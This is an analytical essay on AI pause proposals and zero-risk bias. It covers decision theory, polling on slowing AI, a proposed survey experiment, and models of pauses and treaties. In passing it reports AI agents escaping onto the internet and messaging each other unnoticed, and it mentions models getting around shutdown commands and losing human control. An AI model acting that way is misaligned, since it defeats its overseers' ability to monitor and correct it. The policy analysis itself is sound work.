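| 10% | 9 | 1.1 centuries |
| 2% | 49 | 50 centuries |
| 1% | 99 | No limit |

*Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad 2022) uses this model, which comes from Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski, to calculate the value of reducing extinction risk. That value depends heavily on how long the reduction lasts. Eliminating the risk for this century alone adds exactly one expected century, whether the risk is 20% or 1%, and halving it adds half a century. So for any given starting risk, removing the last percentage point is worth no more than removing the first.

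Eliminating the risk therefore has enormous value only if the risk never returns. Reducing it to zero for ten centuries and then letting it return to its old level adds only ten expected centuries. In *High risk, low reward*, a later version of the argument, Thorstad accepts that permanently eliminating extinction risk would have infinite value in the model, but knows of no proposal that could do it.

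Humanity can have a good chance of lasting even if a recurring risk never reaches zero. Suppose the risk is 10% this century and halves every century after that. The chance of surviving all of them is about 81%. A policy that starts a steady decline in risk can therefore be worth far more than one that eliminates the risk for a century and then lets it return.

If humanity faces a risk only once, eliminating it is worth no more than any other reduction of the same size. Suppose humanity must get through a single dangerous event, and a future of value *V* follows if it does. Each percentage point of risk removed is worth 1% of *V*, so going from 20% to 10% is worth as much as going from 10% to zero.

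Many people who fear extinction hold a view somewhere between these cases. They expect a "time of perils", a few dangerous centuries followed by lasting safety. Thorstad calculated the value of cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18% if the risk later fell to 0.1% per century. The cut adds 16 expected centuries if the dangerous period lasts two centuries, 2.8 if it lasts ten, and only 0.1 if it lasts fifty. Similarly, someone with a 20% chance of dying each day has good reason to spend a lot on surviving the first day if the danger lasts a weekend, but much less reason if it lasts a year, because they will almost certainly die before the year ends anyway.

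Thorstad doubts that lasting safety will come soon, and so doubts that reducing extinction risk has astronomical value if the risk is now high. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner is more hopeful. In Aschenbrenner's model, people in richer societies gain less from further consumption and have more to lose, so they spend more on safety, and under some conditions the risk falls toward zero. According to a comment on Thorstad's forum post, also called *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, this result depends mainly on the assumption that safety research reduces risk exponentially, and fast enough. Thorstad objects that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, while most people who expect a catastrophe fear new technology. Societies may also spend much less on safety than the model assumes, because each country would rather leave the cost to others.

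*The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, by Muñoz Morán, extended the original model to more varied patterns of risk and to reductions that last for different lengths of time. These extensions are useful for AI because nobody knows which pattern applies. If the danger lies in a single transition to superintelligence, the risk is one-off, and equal reductions are equally valuable. If every new generation of models could cause a catastrophe, the risk is recurring, and eliminating it permanently would be worth a large premium, while eliminating it temporarily would not. Thorstad set aside the possibility that advanced AI might itself end the time of perils by managing other risks.

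### A theory that allows some extra weight

All of these calculations use expected utility. In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), the philosopher Lara Buchak argues that a rational person may also care about the overall shape of a gamble, such as how bad its worst outcome is. Buchak's alternative is risk-weighted expected utility. For a gamble with two outcomes, the formula is:

worst outcome + *R*(*p*) × (best outcome − worst outcome)

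Here *p* is the probability of the better outcome, and the function *R* represents the person's attitude to risk. It rises continuously from 0 when *p* is 0 to 1 when *p* is 1. If *R*(*p*) = *p*, the formula gives expected utility. If *R*(*p*) = *p*², the person is risk averse, and an even chance of the better outcome counts for only a quarter of the possible improvement. When there are more than two outcomes, the person starts from the worst one and adds each further improvement, multiplied by *R* of the probability of doing at least that well.

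*Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (Pettigrew 2022) illustrates the theory with a birdwatcher who enjoys every new species equally. She is sure to see 49 new species at one nature reserve, and has an even chance of seeing 100 or none at another. The second reserve has the higher expected utility, 50 against 49, but Pettigrew thinks she could rationally choose the first. With *R*(*p*) = *p*², the second is worth only 25 to her.

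The theory also permits the certainty effect. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, describe two pairs of options that bring this out. Let the small benefit be worth 1 and the large one 10:

| Option | Expected utility | Risk-weighted, with *R*(*p*) = *p*² |
|---|---|---|
| Small benefit for sure | 1 | 1 |
| 98% small, 1% large, 1% nothing | 1.08 | 0.981 |
| 2% chance of the small benefit | 0.02 | 0.0004 |
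| 1% chance of the large benefit | 0.1 | 0.001 |

A person with this attitude takes the sure benefit in the first pair and the chance of the large benefit in the second. This is the same kind of reversal as in the Allais choices, and expected utility theory rules it out.

However, Buchak's theory doesn't automatically justify the usual answer to Zeckhauser's question. If *R* is any power of *p*, such as *p*², and money is worthless to the dead, removing one of four bullets is still worth as much as removing both of two, and more than removing the only one. The usual answer requires an *R* that rises steeply near certainty. For example, suppose *R*(*p*) is 0.7 × *p* up to a probability of 99% and then climbs quickly to 1. If surviving is again worth $1 million, removing the only bullet is worth about $417,000 and removing one of four is worth about $333,000.

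Like prospect theory's decision weights, *R* always rises with the probability, so no version of Buchak's theory justifies the strong form of zero-risk bias.

Critics also doubt that the theory can give certainty extra weight in real life, where outcomes depend on more than one gamble. Someone who receives a guaranteed payment still doesn't know how long they will live or whether their marriage will last. Once the calculation includes those uncertainties, the "sure" option is another gamble and may lose its advantage. The same difficulty would arise for a pause that removed all the risk from AI, because civilization could still end in a pandemic or a nuclear war. Buchak (2017) responded to critics of how the theory handles the Allais choices in *Replies to Commentators*.

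Even if individuals can rationally pay for certainty, a government may have less reason to buy it for them. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine two policies. The first gives Ann the sure small benefit and Bob the 1% chance of the large one, which is what each would choose. The second gives Ann the 98% gamble and Bob the 2% chance. The chances are arranged so that the two policies always produce the same benefits and differ at most in who gets which. Ann and Bob both prefer the first policy, but an impartial official would have trouble justifying a tax on anyone else to pay for it.

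### Risk aversion and extinction

Pettigrew applied Buchak's theory to the future of humanity. In Pettigrew's model, humanity has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a long and happy future, and a 1 in 10 million chance of an equally long future of misery that is as bad as the happy one is good. There is a 1% chance of extinction within a century, and almost all the remaining probability goes to futures of modest value.

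Because the happy future is 100 times as likely as the miserable one, expected utility strongly favors preventing extinction. But suppose *R*(*p*) = *p*^1.5. This is a moderate level of risk aversion, at which the birdwatcher would give up an even chance of seeing 100 species for a guarantee of 36. The miserable future then gets almost five times as much weight as the happy one. Since extinction would prevent both, someone this risk-averse should prefer to make extinction slightly more likely.

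Pettigrew does not recommend acting on this result, and is unsure whether people should reject the theory of value, the theory of choice or something else. The result would also reverse if art, science and other achievements made the happy future more than about 2.5 times as good. A person with this level of risk aversion would then want to prevent extinction.

The example still shows that risk aversion doesn't always favor preventing human extinction, because what it favors depends on which outcome is worst. If someone thinks extinction is the worst result of advanced AI, they may become more supportive of a pause as they become more risk averse. But a person who fears permanent tyranny even more would first need to ask whether a pause would make tyranny less likely.

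Pettigrew also argues that people who are not risk averse should give extra weight to those who are. In one example, a climber is leading a group of eight up a mountain, all roped together. Five would accept the danger of going on, and three would not. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh suggest a simpler explanation for this judgment, that the leader should not expose people to a serious risk of harm without their consent. Their explanation also fits cases where nobody could be harmed. For instance, it seems fine to give someone a raffle ticket instead of its cash value, even if they might be risk averse.

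Future people raise a further problem, because present choices affect who will exist and what attitudes to risk they will have. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine a woman who can have a child in her twenties, with equal chances of a very happy and a very unhappy life, or wait until her thirties and have a different child who will certainly be satisfied. The earlier child would be risk averse and favor the safer choice, while the later child would love risk and favor the gamble. Whichever child she has, that child's attitude implies that she should have chosen differently. Mogensen (2022), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, argues more generally that no known way of combining people's attitudes both respects them and gives acceptable results when the population can vary.

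Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also reject the practical conclusion. Anyone who fears a miserable future can work against its causes, such as permanent totalitarianism, instead of trying to prevent the future altogether. The realistic routes to extinction, including war and uncontrolled AI, could also make any survivors miserable.

Their last example is awkward for anyone who uses Buchak's theory to support a pause, since many supporters want a pause so that there is time to learn more and develop better safeguards. They imagine a risk-averse humanity that regards the future as an unacceptable gamble on its own planet and on a nearby one. Waiting carries no penalty and might give humanity the technology to prevent the gamble on the other planet as well. Yet with *R*(*p*) = *p*², acting at once has a value of −2 under the theory, while waiting has a value of −15.5. This is because waiting adds a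 middling outcome, which takes more weight from the best outcome than from the worst. Under expected utility, gaining an extra option without penalty can never make a person's prospects worse, but under a theory that allows extra weight for certainty, it sometimes can.

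## Other explanations for support for a pause

Polls regularly find that most Americans want AI to develop more slowly. Zero-risk bias could explain this, but so could several other biases or a belief that the risk is high. A limited search found no experiment that tested for zero-risk bias about AI by varying whether a policy eliminates the risk or only reduces it. The closest evidence comes from surveys that varied the alternative to a ban or asked what chance of catastrophe people would accept.

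### What people say about slowing AI

In September 2026, AP-NORC, a polling center run by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, surveyed 2,140 American adults. Sixty-four percent said AI was developing too quickly, 8% said too slowly, and about a quarter said the pace was about right (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). A February survey by Pew Research Center found almost the same share, 63%, saying too quickly (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026).

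Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a survey for the Future of Life Institute that, unlike the previous two questions, asked what should be done about the pace of AI development. Of 2,000 American adults, just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until safety is proven. But nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development, so at least a third must have supported both.

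Forced choices show which of two policies people prefer. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) had 1,007 likely voters choose between pairs of policies. One policy would have banned companies from building systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe.

| Choice | Result |
|---|---|
| Ban or no regulation | Ban 63%, no regulation 17%, not sure 20% |
| Ban or mandatory safety standards | Standards 66%, ban 21%, not sure 13% |
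| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | Standards 78%, no regulation 8%, not sure 14% |

Support for the ban fell by two-thirds when the alternative was safety standards. Support for a ban on local data centers also fell, by a third, from 57% when the alternative was data centers with no AI rules to 38% when it was data centers with safety rules.

This is some evidence against zero-risk bias as the main explanation. A voter who wanted to eliminate the risk, and thought only a ban would do so, should have chosen the ban both times. But the pollsters described the standards as preventing AI from helping to make bioweapons or escaping human control, so some voters may have thought the standards would also eliminate the risk, without the losses of a ban. The voters also came from an opt-in web panel, which is less reliable than a random sample, though sampling problems are unlikely to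 explain a drop of 42 points.

In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it. This is weak evidence that respondents demand certainty, because people tend to agree with one-sided statements and "demonstrate control" could mean anything from a good safety record to a mathematical proof. "Until safety is proven" is just as vague. A pollster could replace it with "until the risk is below 1 in 1,000" and see whether support falls.

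### What chance of catastrophe people would accept

The closest thing to a direct test is an Australian survey of 933 people, which Noetel (2026) describes in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*. Eighty percent would support delaying advanced AI by 10 years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority supported even a 50-year delay. Most respondents were therefore willing to accept a long delay that still left some risk. But the survey didn't include an option that eliminated the risk, so it can't show whether that would have been even more popular.

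Another answer looks more like an attachment to zero risk. Half of the respondents would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years. If the catastrophe would kill everyone and the average person has 40 years left to live, a 1% risk takes away an average of 0.4 years per person, while a 99% chance of 20 more years adds 19.8. Someone who cared only about how long people now alive will live should easily accept that trade.

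Someone who cares about future generations could reasonably refuse a 1% risk of catastrophe. Under expected utility, refusing makes sense if the catastrophe would be more than 99 times as bad as the benefits are good, and many people might think that about human extinction. Others may have doubted the promised benefits, or refused to name any benefit that would make the risk acceptable, as many Greensboro shoppers did. Asking the same people whether they would accept a rise from 10% to 11% for the same benefits would help separate these explanations from zero-risk bias. If many more accepted, they would be giving extra weight to the first percentage point.

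The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports a survey that asked national security professionals to estimate the risk and to give the highest risk they would accept. According to Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) in *AI and the Future of National Security*, the survey was modeled on a decision the physicist Arthur Compton faced in 1942, when he had to estimate the chance that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere and then decide whether to go ahead. The survey, which the Future of Life Institute supported, had 111 respondents, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

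Sixty-one percent of respondents put the chance of an AI catastrophe at or above the highest they would accept for the sake of American leadership in AI. Only 40% thought there was at least a 5% chance of a catastrophe by 2050, defined as one that kills at least 10 million people. If respondents had the same catastrophe in mind for both questions, at least 21% put the chance below 5% but still at or above the highest they would accept.

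Some of the 61% may accept a few percent risk of catastrophe but think the actual risk is higher. Others may accept no risk at all, and they would count toward the 61% even if they thought a catastrophe was almost impossible. The other 39% put the risk below the most they would accept, so their limit must be above zero. Publishing the limits would show how many of the 61% set theirs at zero.

### A high estimate of the risk

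The simplest explanation for support for a pause is that people think AI is very dangerous. Half of Bryson Gillette's respondents thought it very likely that advanced AI would significantly harm humanity if companies developed it without proper safeguards. In Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025), 25% of 3,543 Australians said AI presented a risk of human extinction within 20 years, up from 20% in 2023.

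Many supporters of a pause may not be thinking about catastrophe. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that warnings about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize them. Warnings about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. A parent who wants a pause to protect a child from chatbots might want it just as much if the chance of extinction were zero.

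A general dislike of risk probably also contributes. *Support for AI Development* (2024) reports that people who described themselves as more willing to take risks supported AI development more. Each extra point of willingness, on a scale from 0 to 10, went with a rise of about 0.2 points in support. But a cautious person can weigh risks consistently, without giving special weight to reducing a risk to zero.

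### Status quo bias, omission bias and ambiguity aversion

Status quo bias is a preference for the present state of affairs just because it is the present one. In 1989 the economist Jack Knetsch gave one group of students a mug and offered to swap it for a chocolate bar, and 89% kept the mug. A second group got the chocolate first, and 90% kept it. A third group could choose either, and 56% took the mug. The students' tastes can't explain such a large difference between groups. Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler later made the difference disappear by changing the procedure, so the bias may depend heavily on how the choice is presented.

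A person with status quo bias might support a pause because it keeps AI at its present level. But rapid progress is also part of the status quo, so someone used to a new model every few months might see a pause as the disruption.

Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm caused by action as worse than equal or greater harm caused by inaction. In 1990 Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron asked people to imagine a disease that could kill a child and a vaccine that prevented it but could also kill. Many were reluctant to vaccinate even when the vaccine was much less likely than the disease to kill the child. Terry Connolly and Jochen Reb later argued that this method exaggerated the bias. Some parents may also have had a moral reason to avoid causing a death themselves, and acting on that reason is harder to call a mistake.

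Omission bias could make deaths caused by a new AI system seem worse than deaths from a disease that the system would have cured. This favors a pause if a voter is thinking about developers' actions, but it favors proceeding if the voter is thinking about Congress, because a pause requires a new law and deaths from delayed cures would then result from lawmakers' actions.

Status quo bias and omission bias often favor the same option, because doing nothing usually leaves things as they are. In 1992 Ritov and Baron separated the two biases by using cases where doing nothing would lead to change, and people still tended to prefer doing nothing. AI policy is a real case of this kind, since AI will keep changing if lawmakers do nothing.

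Ambiguity aversion is a preference for known odds over unknown ones. Daniel Ellsberg described the standard demonstration in 1961. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. Many people prefer to draw from the first urn whether the prize is for drawing red or for drawing black. No belief about the second urn justifies both preferences, because if red has less than a 50% chance there, black must have more.

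Nobody knows the odds of an AI catastrophe, so a person who dislikes ambiguity may support a pause to avoid the risk. Consistent with this, Schade and colleagues found that people would pay more for insurance when the probabilities were vague. But the consequences of a pause are also uncertain, and someone who worries mainly about a secret project in another country might see proceeding as the more familiar danger.

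### The reversal test

In 2006 the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a way to detect status quo bias. If someone thinks that increasing some quantity would be bad and that decreasing it would be bad too, they are claiming that the present amount is about the best available, and they should be able to explain why. If they can't, status quo bias is a likely reason for their view. Bostrom and Ord's main example was human intelligence, which many people would not want to raise with drugs or genetic changes but would not want to lower either.

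The test applies to the speed of AI development. The 64% of Americans in the AP-NORC survey who thought AI was developing too quickly pass it because they want the speed to change. The quarter who thought the pace was about right need to explain why both a slower and a faster pace would be worse, as does anyone else who opposes both a slowdown and a speedup. They may have a good reason, such as that a slower pace would lead to more deaths and a faster one would leave too little time for safety testing.

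The test is harder for supporters of a pause to pass when it is applied to AI's capability rather than the speed of its development. Someone who would halt AI at its present level, but would not go back to the models of 2023, has to explain why the present level is the right place to stop. They could reply that people have experience with today's models and none with stronger ones. A supporter of a temporary pause could add that today's level doesn't have to be ideal, as long as staying there is safer than moving to the next level before researchers know more.

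Bostrom and Ord also proposed a double reversal test. Suppose an earthquake destroyed several chip factories and halved the pace of AI development, and people spent ten years getting used to the slower pace. A person who opposes slowing down today, but would not want the government to restore the old pace after those ten years, seems to be attached to whatever pace they are used to.

The main objection to these tests is that preferring what already exists may be reasonable. The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that people have reason to keep a valuable thing even when they could replace it with something somewhat better, and Jacob Nebel used this idea in 2015 to question whether status quo bias is always irrational. For this reason, a person might not want AI to replace human teachers and doctors, even if it did the job better. The objection gives less support to keeping the present pace of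 AI development, because hardly anyone values a rate of progress for its own sake.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

Each of these explanations predicts that some people will support a pause, but they make different predictions about what would change people's minds:

| Explanation | Why someone might support a pause | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-risk bias | A pause seems to eliminate the risk | Support drops when a tiny risk remains |
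| Status quo bias | A pause keeps AI as it is | Support is higher when a pause is already in force |
| Omission bias | Causing harm seems worse than allowing it | Support is higher when a pause continues without a vote |
| Ambiguity aversion | Nobody knows the odds | Support is lower when experts agree on the odds |
| High estimate of the risk | A pause prevents a large expected loss | Support rises with people's own estimates |
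| Worry about jobs or children | A pause delays other harms | Support hardly depends on the chance of catastrophe |

A survey experiment could test all of these predictions. Every respondent would read that a ten-year pause would lower a one-off risk of catastrophe by five percentage points and delay new medical treatments by ten years. Researchers would randomly assign the starting risk. The last column uses Tversky and Kahneman's formula to show how far each cut lowers the decision weight:

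| Risk without and with a pause | Share of the risk removed | Fall in decision weight |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 0 | 100% | 0.111 |
| 5.1% and 0.1% | 98% | 0.104 |
| 10% and 5% | 50% | 0.059 |
| 20% and 15% | 25% | 0.040 |

If people maximized expected utility, support would be about the same for all four cuts. It might be slightly higher for the later ones, because only survivors would be harmed by waiting for treatments. People who think in proportions would support the 5% and 5.1% versions almost equally and the others less. The formula gives the same order, though it is unreliable for a risk as small as 0.1%. A sharp drop between the 5% and 5.1% versions would therefore be the clearest sign that people were responding to the risk reaching zero.

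Researchers would also randomly assign one of three legal situations:

- AI development is under way and will continue unless Congress votes to pause it.
- A pause is in force and will continue unless Congress votes to end it.
- A pause is in force but will expire unless Congress votes to renew it.

If Congress does nothing, development proceeds when it is already under way or when a pause is about to expire, but stays paused when the pause has no end date. The two kinds of pause differ only in this default, so any difference in support for pausing between them would point to omission bias. Development under way and an expiring pause have the same default but different starting points, so a difference between them would point to status quo bias.

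To test for ambiguity aversion, researchers could tell half of the people who see the 10% version that experts agree on that figure. The others would read that estimates run from 1% to 19% and average 10%. Both groups would read that experts agree on a figure of 5% for a pause.

A respondent who reads that a pause would eliminate the risk may still think that a 3% risk would remain. Researchers should ask respondents afterward to estimate the risk themselves and to name any other harms they had in mind. They should also measure how strongly people support the pause. They could follow *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), which averages answers to three questions about slowing AI, each on a seven-point scale. One question is worded in the opposite direction to catch people who agree with everything.

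The experiment would need about 6,400 people, or 1,600 for each of the four cuts, to reliably detect a difference of five percentage points between two cuts. This assumes that about half of respondents would support a pause. The comparison of legal situations could use the same people.

Comparing equal cuts in risk can show whether people place extra value on reaching zero, but it can't show the strong form of zero-risk bias. To test for the strong form, researchers could add a group for whom a pause lowers the risk from 4% to zero. That is a cut of four percentage points, compared with five for the pause that lowers the risk from 5.1% to 0.1%. If the smaller cut got clearly more support, people would be giving up one percentage point of risk reduction to eliminate the last 0.1 points.

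## How much risk a pause removes, and when it would end

A survey researcher can ask people to assume that a pause would cut a risk from 5% to zero. Supporters of real pauses have to argue for a figure, and few give one. But their writings show whether they expect a pause to eliminate the risk from AI, reduce it, or give others time in which they might reduce it.

### What supporters of a pause promise

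The organizers of the 2023 open letter mainly wanted time. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) says that labs should develop powerful systems only once people are confident that "their effects will be positive and their risks will be manageable," which allows for some remaining risk. It also says that this confidence should increase with the size of a system's potential effects, much as someone maximizing expected utility would want worse outcomes to be less likely. Labs and outside experts would spend the pause writing shared safety protocols. The institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) admits that the wider reforms the organizers wanted would take longer than six months, so they can't have expected the danger to be over by then.

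The letter sounds stricter where it says the protocols should make AI systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt." That standard leaves room for error even in criminal trials, and American judges who have put a number on it have typically chosen about 90% certainty. The signatories presumably wanted much less than a 10% chance of catastrophe, but they gave no figure. Their footnote cites a principle that AI should not pose "unreasonable safety risk", which implies that some risk is reasonable.

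Critics read the letter as demanding zero risk anyway. In *An AI 'Pause' Would Be a Disaster for Innovation* (2023), Bloomberg Opinion's editors quoted the sentence about manageable risks and called it a formula for stagnation. They objected that nobody can be "fully confident" that a technology will "only have positive effects," but they had added the words "fully" and "only" themselves. A fairer objection would have been that the signatories never said how much risk counts as manageable.

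The 2025 statement would keep its ban until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that development "will be done safely and controllably", as the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* puts it. At least one signatory, the blogger thezvi, took "safely" to allow some risk, and in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* wanted a level that was "Not zero, but far lower than it is now or will be soon."

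Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute come closer to promising that a pause would eliminate the risk. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, and they call for a worldwide ban. Later that year, colleagues at the institute drafted a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to limit the computing power used in training and to stop dangerous research. The drafters thought the treaty would be enough if governments adopted it at once, but they warned that better ways of developing AI could weaken it.

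Sanders uses the strongest wording. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by his office, he proposed banning systems "that humanity cannot fully control." Taken literally, that is close to a demand for zero risk. But the bill itself allows for failure. It would imprison violators for up to 20 years and have the new federal agency supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, a provision lawmakers would not need if they were certain the ban would work.

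| Proposal | What supporters want it to do | When development could resume |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 letter | Buy at least six months for safety work | When people are confident that the risks are manageable |
| 2025 statement | Prevent superintelligence for now | When there is scientific consensus and public support |
| 2025 book and draft treaty | Prevent superintelligence worldwide | When people know how to build it safely |
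| 2026 bill: the pause | Buy time to set up a regulator | When the regulator has rules and a review process |
| 2026 bill: the ban | Prevent superintelligence permanently | Never, unless Congress changes the law |

### A high risk needs no extra weight on zero

Someone who thinks that AI will probably kill everyone has a good reason to support even a treaty that only partly reduces the risk. Suppose the risk of extinction is 90% without a treaty and 50% with one. If survival is worth 1 and extinction 0, the treaty raises expected utility by 0.4, before subtracting any losses from delay. Zero-risk bias can't explain support for this treaty, because the treaty leaves a 50% chance of extinction.

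Prospect theory's formula suggests that people would undervalue a treaty that cut the probability of extinction from 90% to 50%. The probability falls by 0.40, but its decision weight falls by only 0.321, from 0.775 to 0.454. The same formula implies that people overvalue a cut from 5% to zero. Misweighting would therefore make Yudkowsky and Soares's argument less persuasive when a treaty would leave a large risk.

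Disputing the probability is a better way to challenge their argument. Someone who puts the risk at 10% rather than 90%, and expects the treaty to cut it by the same proportion, should value the treaty only a ninth as much, so the downsides of delay matter much more by comparison.

### What a pause leaves in place

An American law would not stop other governments, or companies that hide their work, from developing advanced AI. According to Roll Call, Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. The bill would make such an agreement a goal of US policy, but the domestic pause would not depend on one.

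A pause would also leave existing models in place. Sanders's office cites an incident from July 2026 to support its case, in which more than 1,000 of OpenAI's agents found a way onto the internet and sent each other tens of thousands of messages. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. The incident is a reason to worry about stronger models, but a halt to training new ones would not remove the models involved. Companies could make them more capable during a pause by giving them better tools and more computing power. The 2023 letter did not cover systems already on the market. The 2026 bill would do more, because the new agency would monitor AI systems and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as getting around shutdown commands.

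Other catastrophes during a pause count against it only if advanced AI would have prevented them. Suppose the chance of a pandemic that ends civilization is 0.1% a year, and advanced AI would halve it. A ten-year pause would then add about half a percentage point of risk. If advanced AI would instead double the chance by helping people design viruses, the same pause would remove about one percentage point.

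The end of a pause may also be dangerous. If chips keep improving while training stops, labs could make several years' progress in a few months once governments lift the restrictions, leaving less time to notice and fix problems.

### When zero depends on enforcement

A law against superintelligence eliminates the risk of dying from it only if nobody builds it, which the law does not guarantee. Overlooking this is pseudocertainty, and it has worse consequences here than in Tversky and Kahneman's two-stage game, where the stage people ignored was the same whichever option they chose. The chance that a ban fails applies only if there is a ban, so ignoring it makes the ban look safer than it is.

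Suppose that proceeding openly carries a 10% risk of catastrophe and that a ban reduces this to zero if it holds. If the ban fails, a secret project builds superintelligence in a hurry and without inspectors, at a risk of 20%. The residual risk is the chance of failure multiplied by 20%:

| Chance that the ban fails | Residual risk | Change compared with proceeding |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 points lower |
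| 10% | 2% | 8 points lower |
| 30% | 6% | 4 points lower |
| 50% | 10% | None |
| 70% | 14% | 4 points higher |

A ban with a 30% chance of failure is still worth something, but much less than a perfect one. Someone who forgets that the ban might fail thinks it cuts the risk of catastrophe from 10% to zero, which lowers the decision weight of catastrophe by 0.170. The real cut, from 10% to 6%, lowers it by only 0.045, so this person values the ban about 3.75 times as much as they otherwise would. Most of the exaggeration, a factor of 2.5, comes from overestimating how much risk the ban removes. The other factor of 1.5 comes from giving extra weight to zero risk. Remembering that the ban might fail would remove both.

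The example also shows that a ban can raise the risk only if breaking it makes development more dangerous, for instance because the people who break it are more careless. Supporters and opponents of a ban therefore need to argue about whether secret projects would be more dangerous than open ones. If they were not, even a ban that usually failed would lower the risk.

### Pausing while computing power grows

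Even a pause that everyone obeys can raise or lower the risk, depending on when it starts. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a single frontier lab during the period between AI that can automate software engineering and AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Its numbers mostly come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, the period lasts 18 months at full speed and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, defined as people permanently losing control of AI. Three-quarters of that risk comes in the last three months.

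Gan distinguishes the risk of having a dangerous model in the world, which grows every month, from the risk of training a stronger one, which grows with each gain in capability, however long the gain takes. A pause stops only the second kind of risk, and the lab's computing power doubles every six months during the pause.

A pause can reduce risk even if researchers learn nothing from it. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause at the start adds little risk, because the first model is not very dangerous. The lab then resumes with four times the computing power and spends less time at each of the dangerous levels that follow. The chance of catastrophe falls by 4.72 percentage points. But if the lab waits until after month 12.8 to pause, it spends an extra year with a much more dangerous model, and the risk rises.

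| Policy | Does safety research work? | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | Either way | 75% |
| 12-month pause at the start | No | About 70% |
| Steady slowdown from 18 months to 30 | No | About 80% |
| 12-month pause at the start, with extra safety research | Yes | 15% |

The steady slowdown raises the risk because the lab spends longer with every dangerous model and learns nothing from the extra time. The 15% in the last row depends on the assumption that each month of safety research, at the lab's usual level of effort, removes 8.3% of all later danger. During the pause, the lab moves the computing power it had used to improve its models into safety research. It then develops new models at the original pace instead of rushing to catch up. Nobody has measured the 8.3%, which Gan chose so that a simpler pause would match the AI Futures Project's judgment that strict regulation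 could cut the risk to 40%.

The benefit of a pause in which no one learns anything depends on the more doubtful assumption that each gain in capability is equally dangerous at any speed. If rushing makes each gain more dangerous, fast catch-up after a pause could raise the risk. Gan also assumes that the danger ends once AI reaches the highest level in the model. If it doesn't, moving quickly through the earlier levels helps less.

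The 75% is also high compared with other estimates. Gan cites a group of forecasters who put the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, and surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5% to 10%. The model is therefore more useful for showing what the effect of a pause depends on than for predicting how large that effect would be.

### Racing and pausing together

A companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), adds a rival country six months behind the leader. If the leader stops, the rival needs 12 months to catch up, because at first about 81% of its progress comes from the leader's ideas, and it has fewer left to copy as the gap closes.

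If both countries race, the chance of catastrophe is 80%. If both pause for 12 months while safety research continues, it falls to 27%. If only the leader pauses for 12 months, it falls to 29%, but the leader can't pause for longer without letting the rival overtake it. Two countries pausing together can wait longer, and the risk falls to 7% after 24 months and 2.3% after 36.

All these figures assume that the first country to reach the highest level of AI ends the danger from the other country's AI too, perhaps by using its own AI for defense. If each country instead remains dangerous until it reaches that level itself, the results are much worse:

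| Policy | First to finish ends both dangers | Each country must finish |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 99% |
| Leader alone pauses for 12 months | 29% | 94% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% | 79% |

The second assumption hardly changes the result of a race, but under it the long joint pause helps only modestly instead of nearly solving the problem. Much of the remaining risk comes from the rival, which Gan assumes learns about safety half as fast as the leader does at its normal pace. Sharing safety research could therefore matter as much as the length of the pause.

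The figures for joint pauses also assume that neither country cheats. Suppose there is a 25% chance that a 24-month agreement collapses immediately and the countries race. On Gan's more favorable assumption, the overall risk is then 0.75 × 7% + 0.25 × 80%, or about 25%, which is more than three times the figure for an agreement that holds. (A later collapse would do less damage, because both countries would keep what they had learned about safety.)

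Cheating becomes more tempting over time. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a rival that secretly restarts can catch up faster. Catching up would take 12 months at the start of the pause, 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two years. The leader therefore has less time to notice and respond, and both countries have to pay for more monitoring. In Gan's main example, monitoring stops being worth its cost to both countries after 18.9 months, so an agreement on these terms would not last the 24 months needed to reach 7%. If the countries also verified that they were doing the same safety research, the agreement could last 25.5 months. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend it to 31.8 months, and doubling the cost would prevent it altogether.

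Even an agreement that both countries have good reason to keep is far from secure. At the start, the cheapest monitoring that deters cheating in the model would have only a 32% chance of catching a secret restart in time, so a government that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three.

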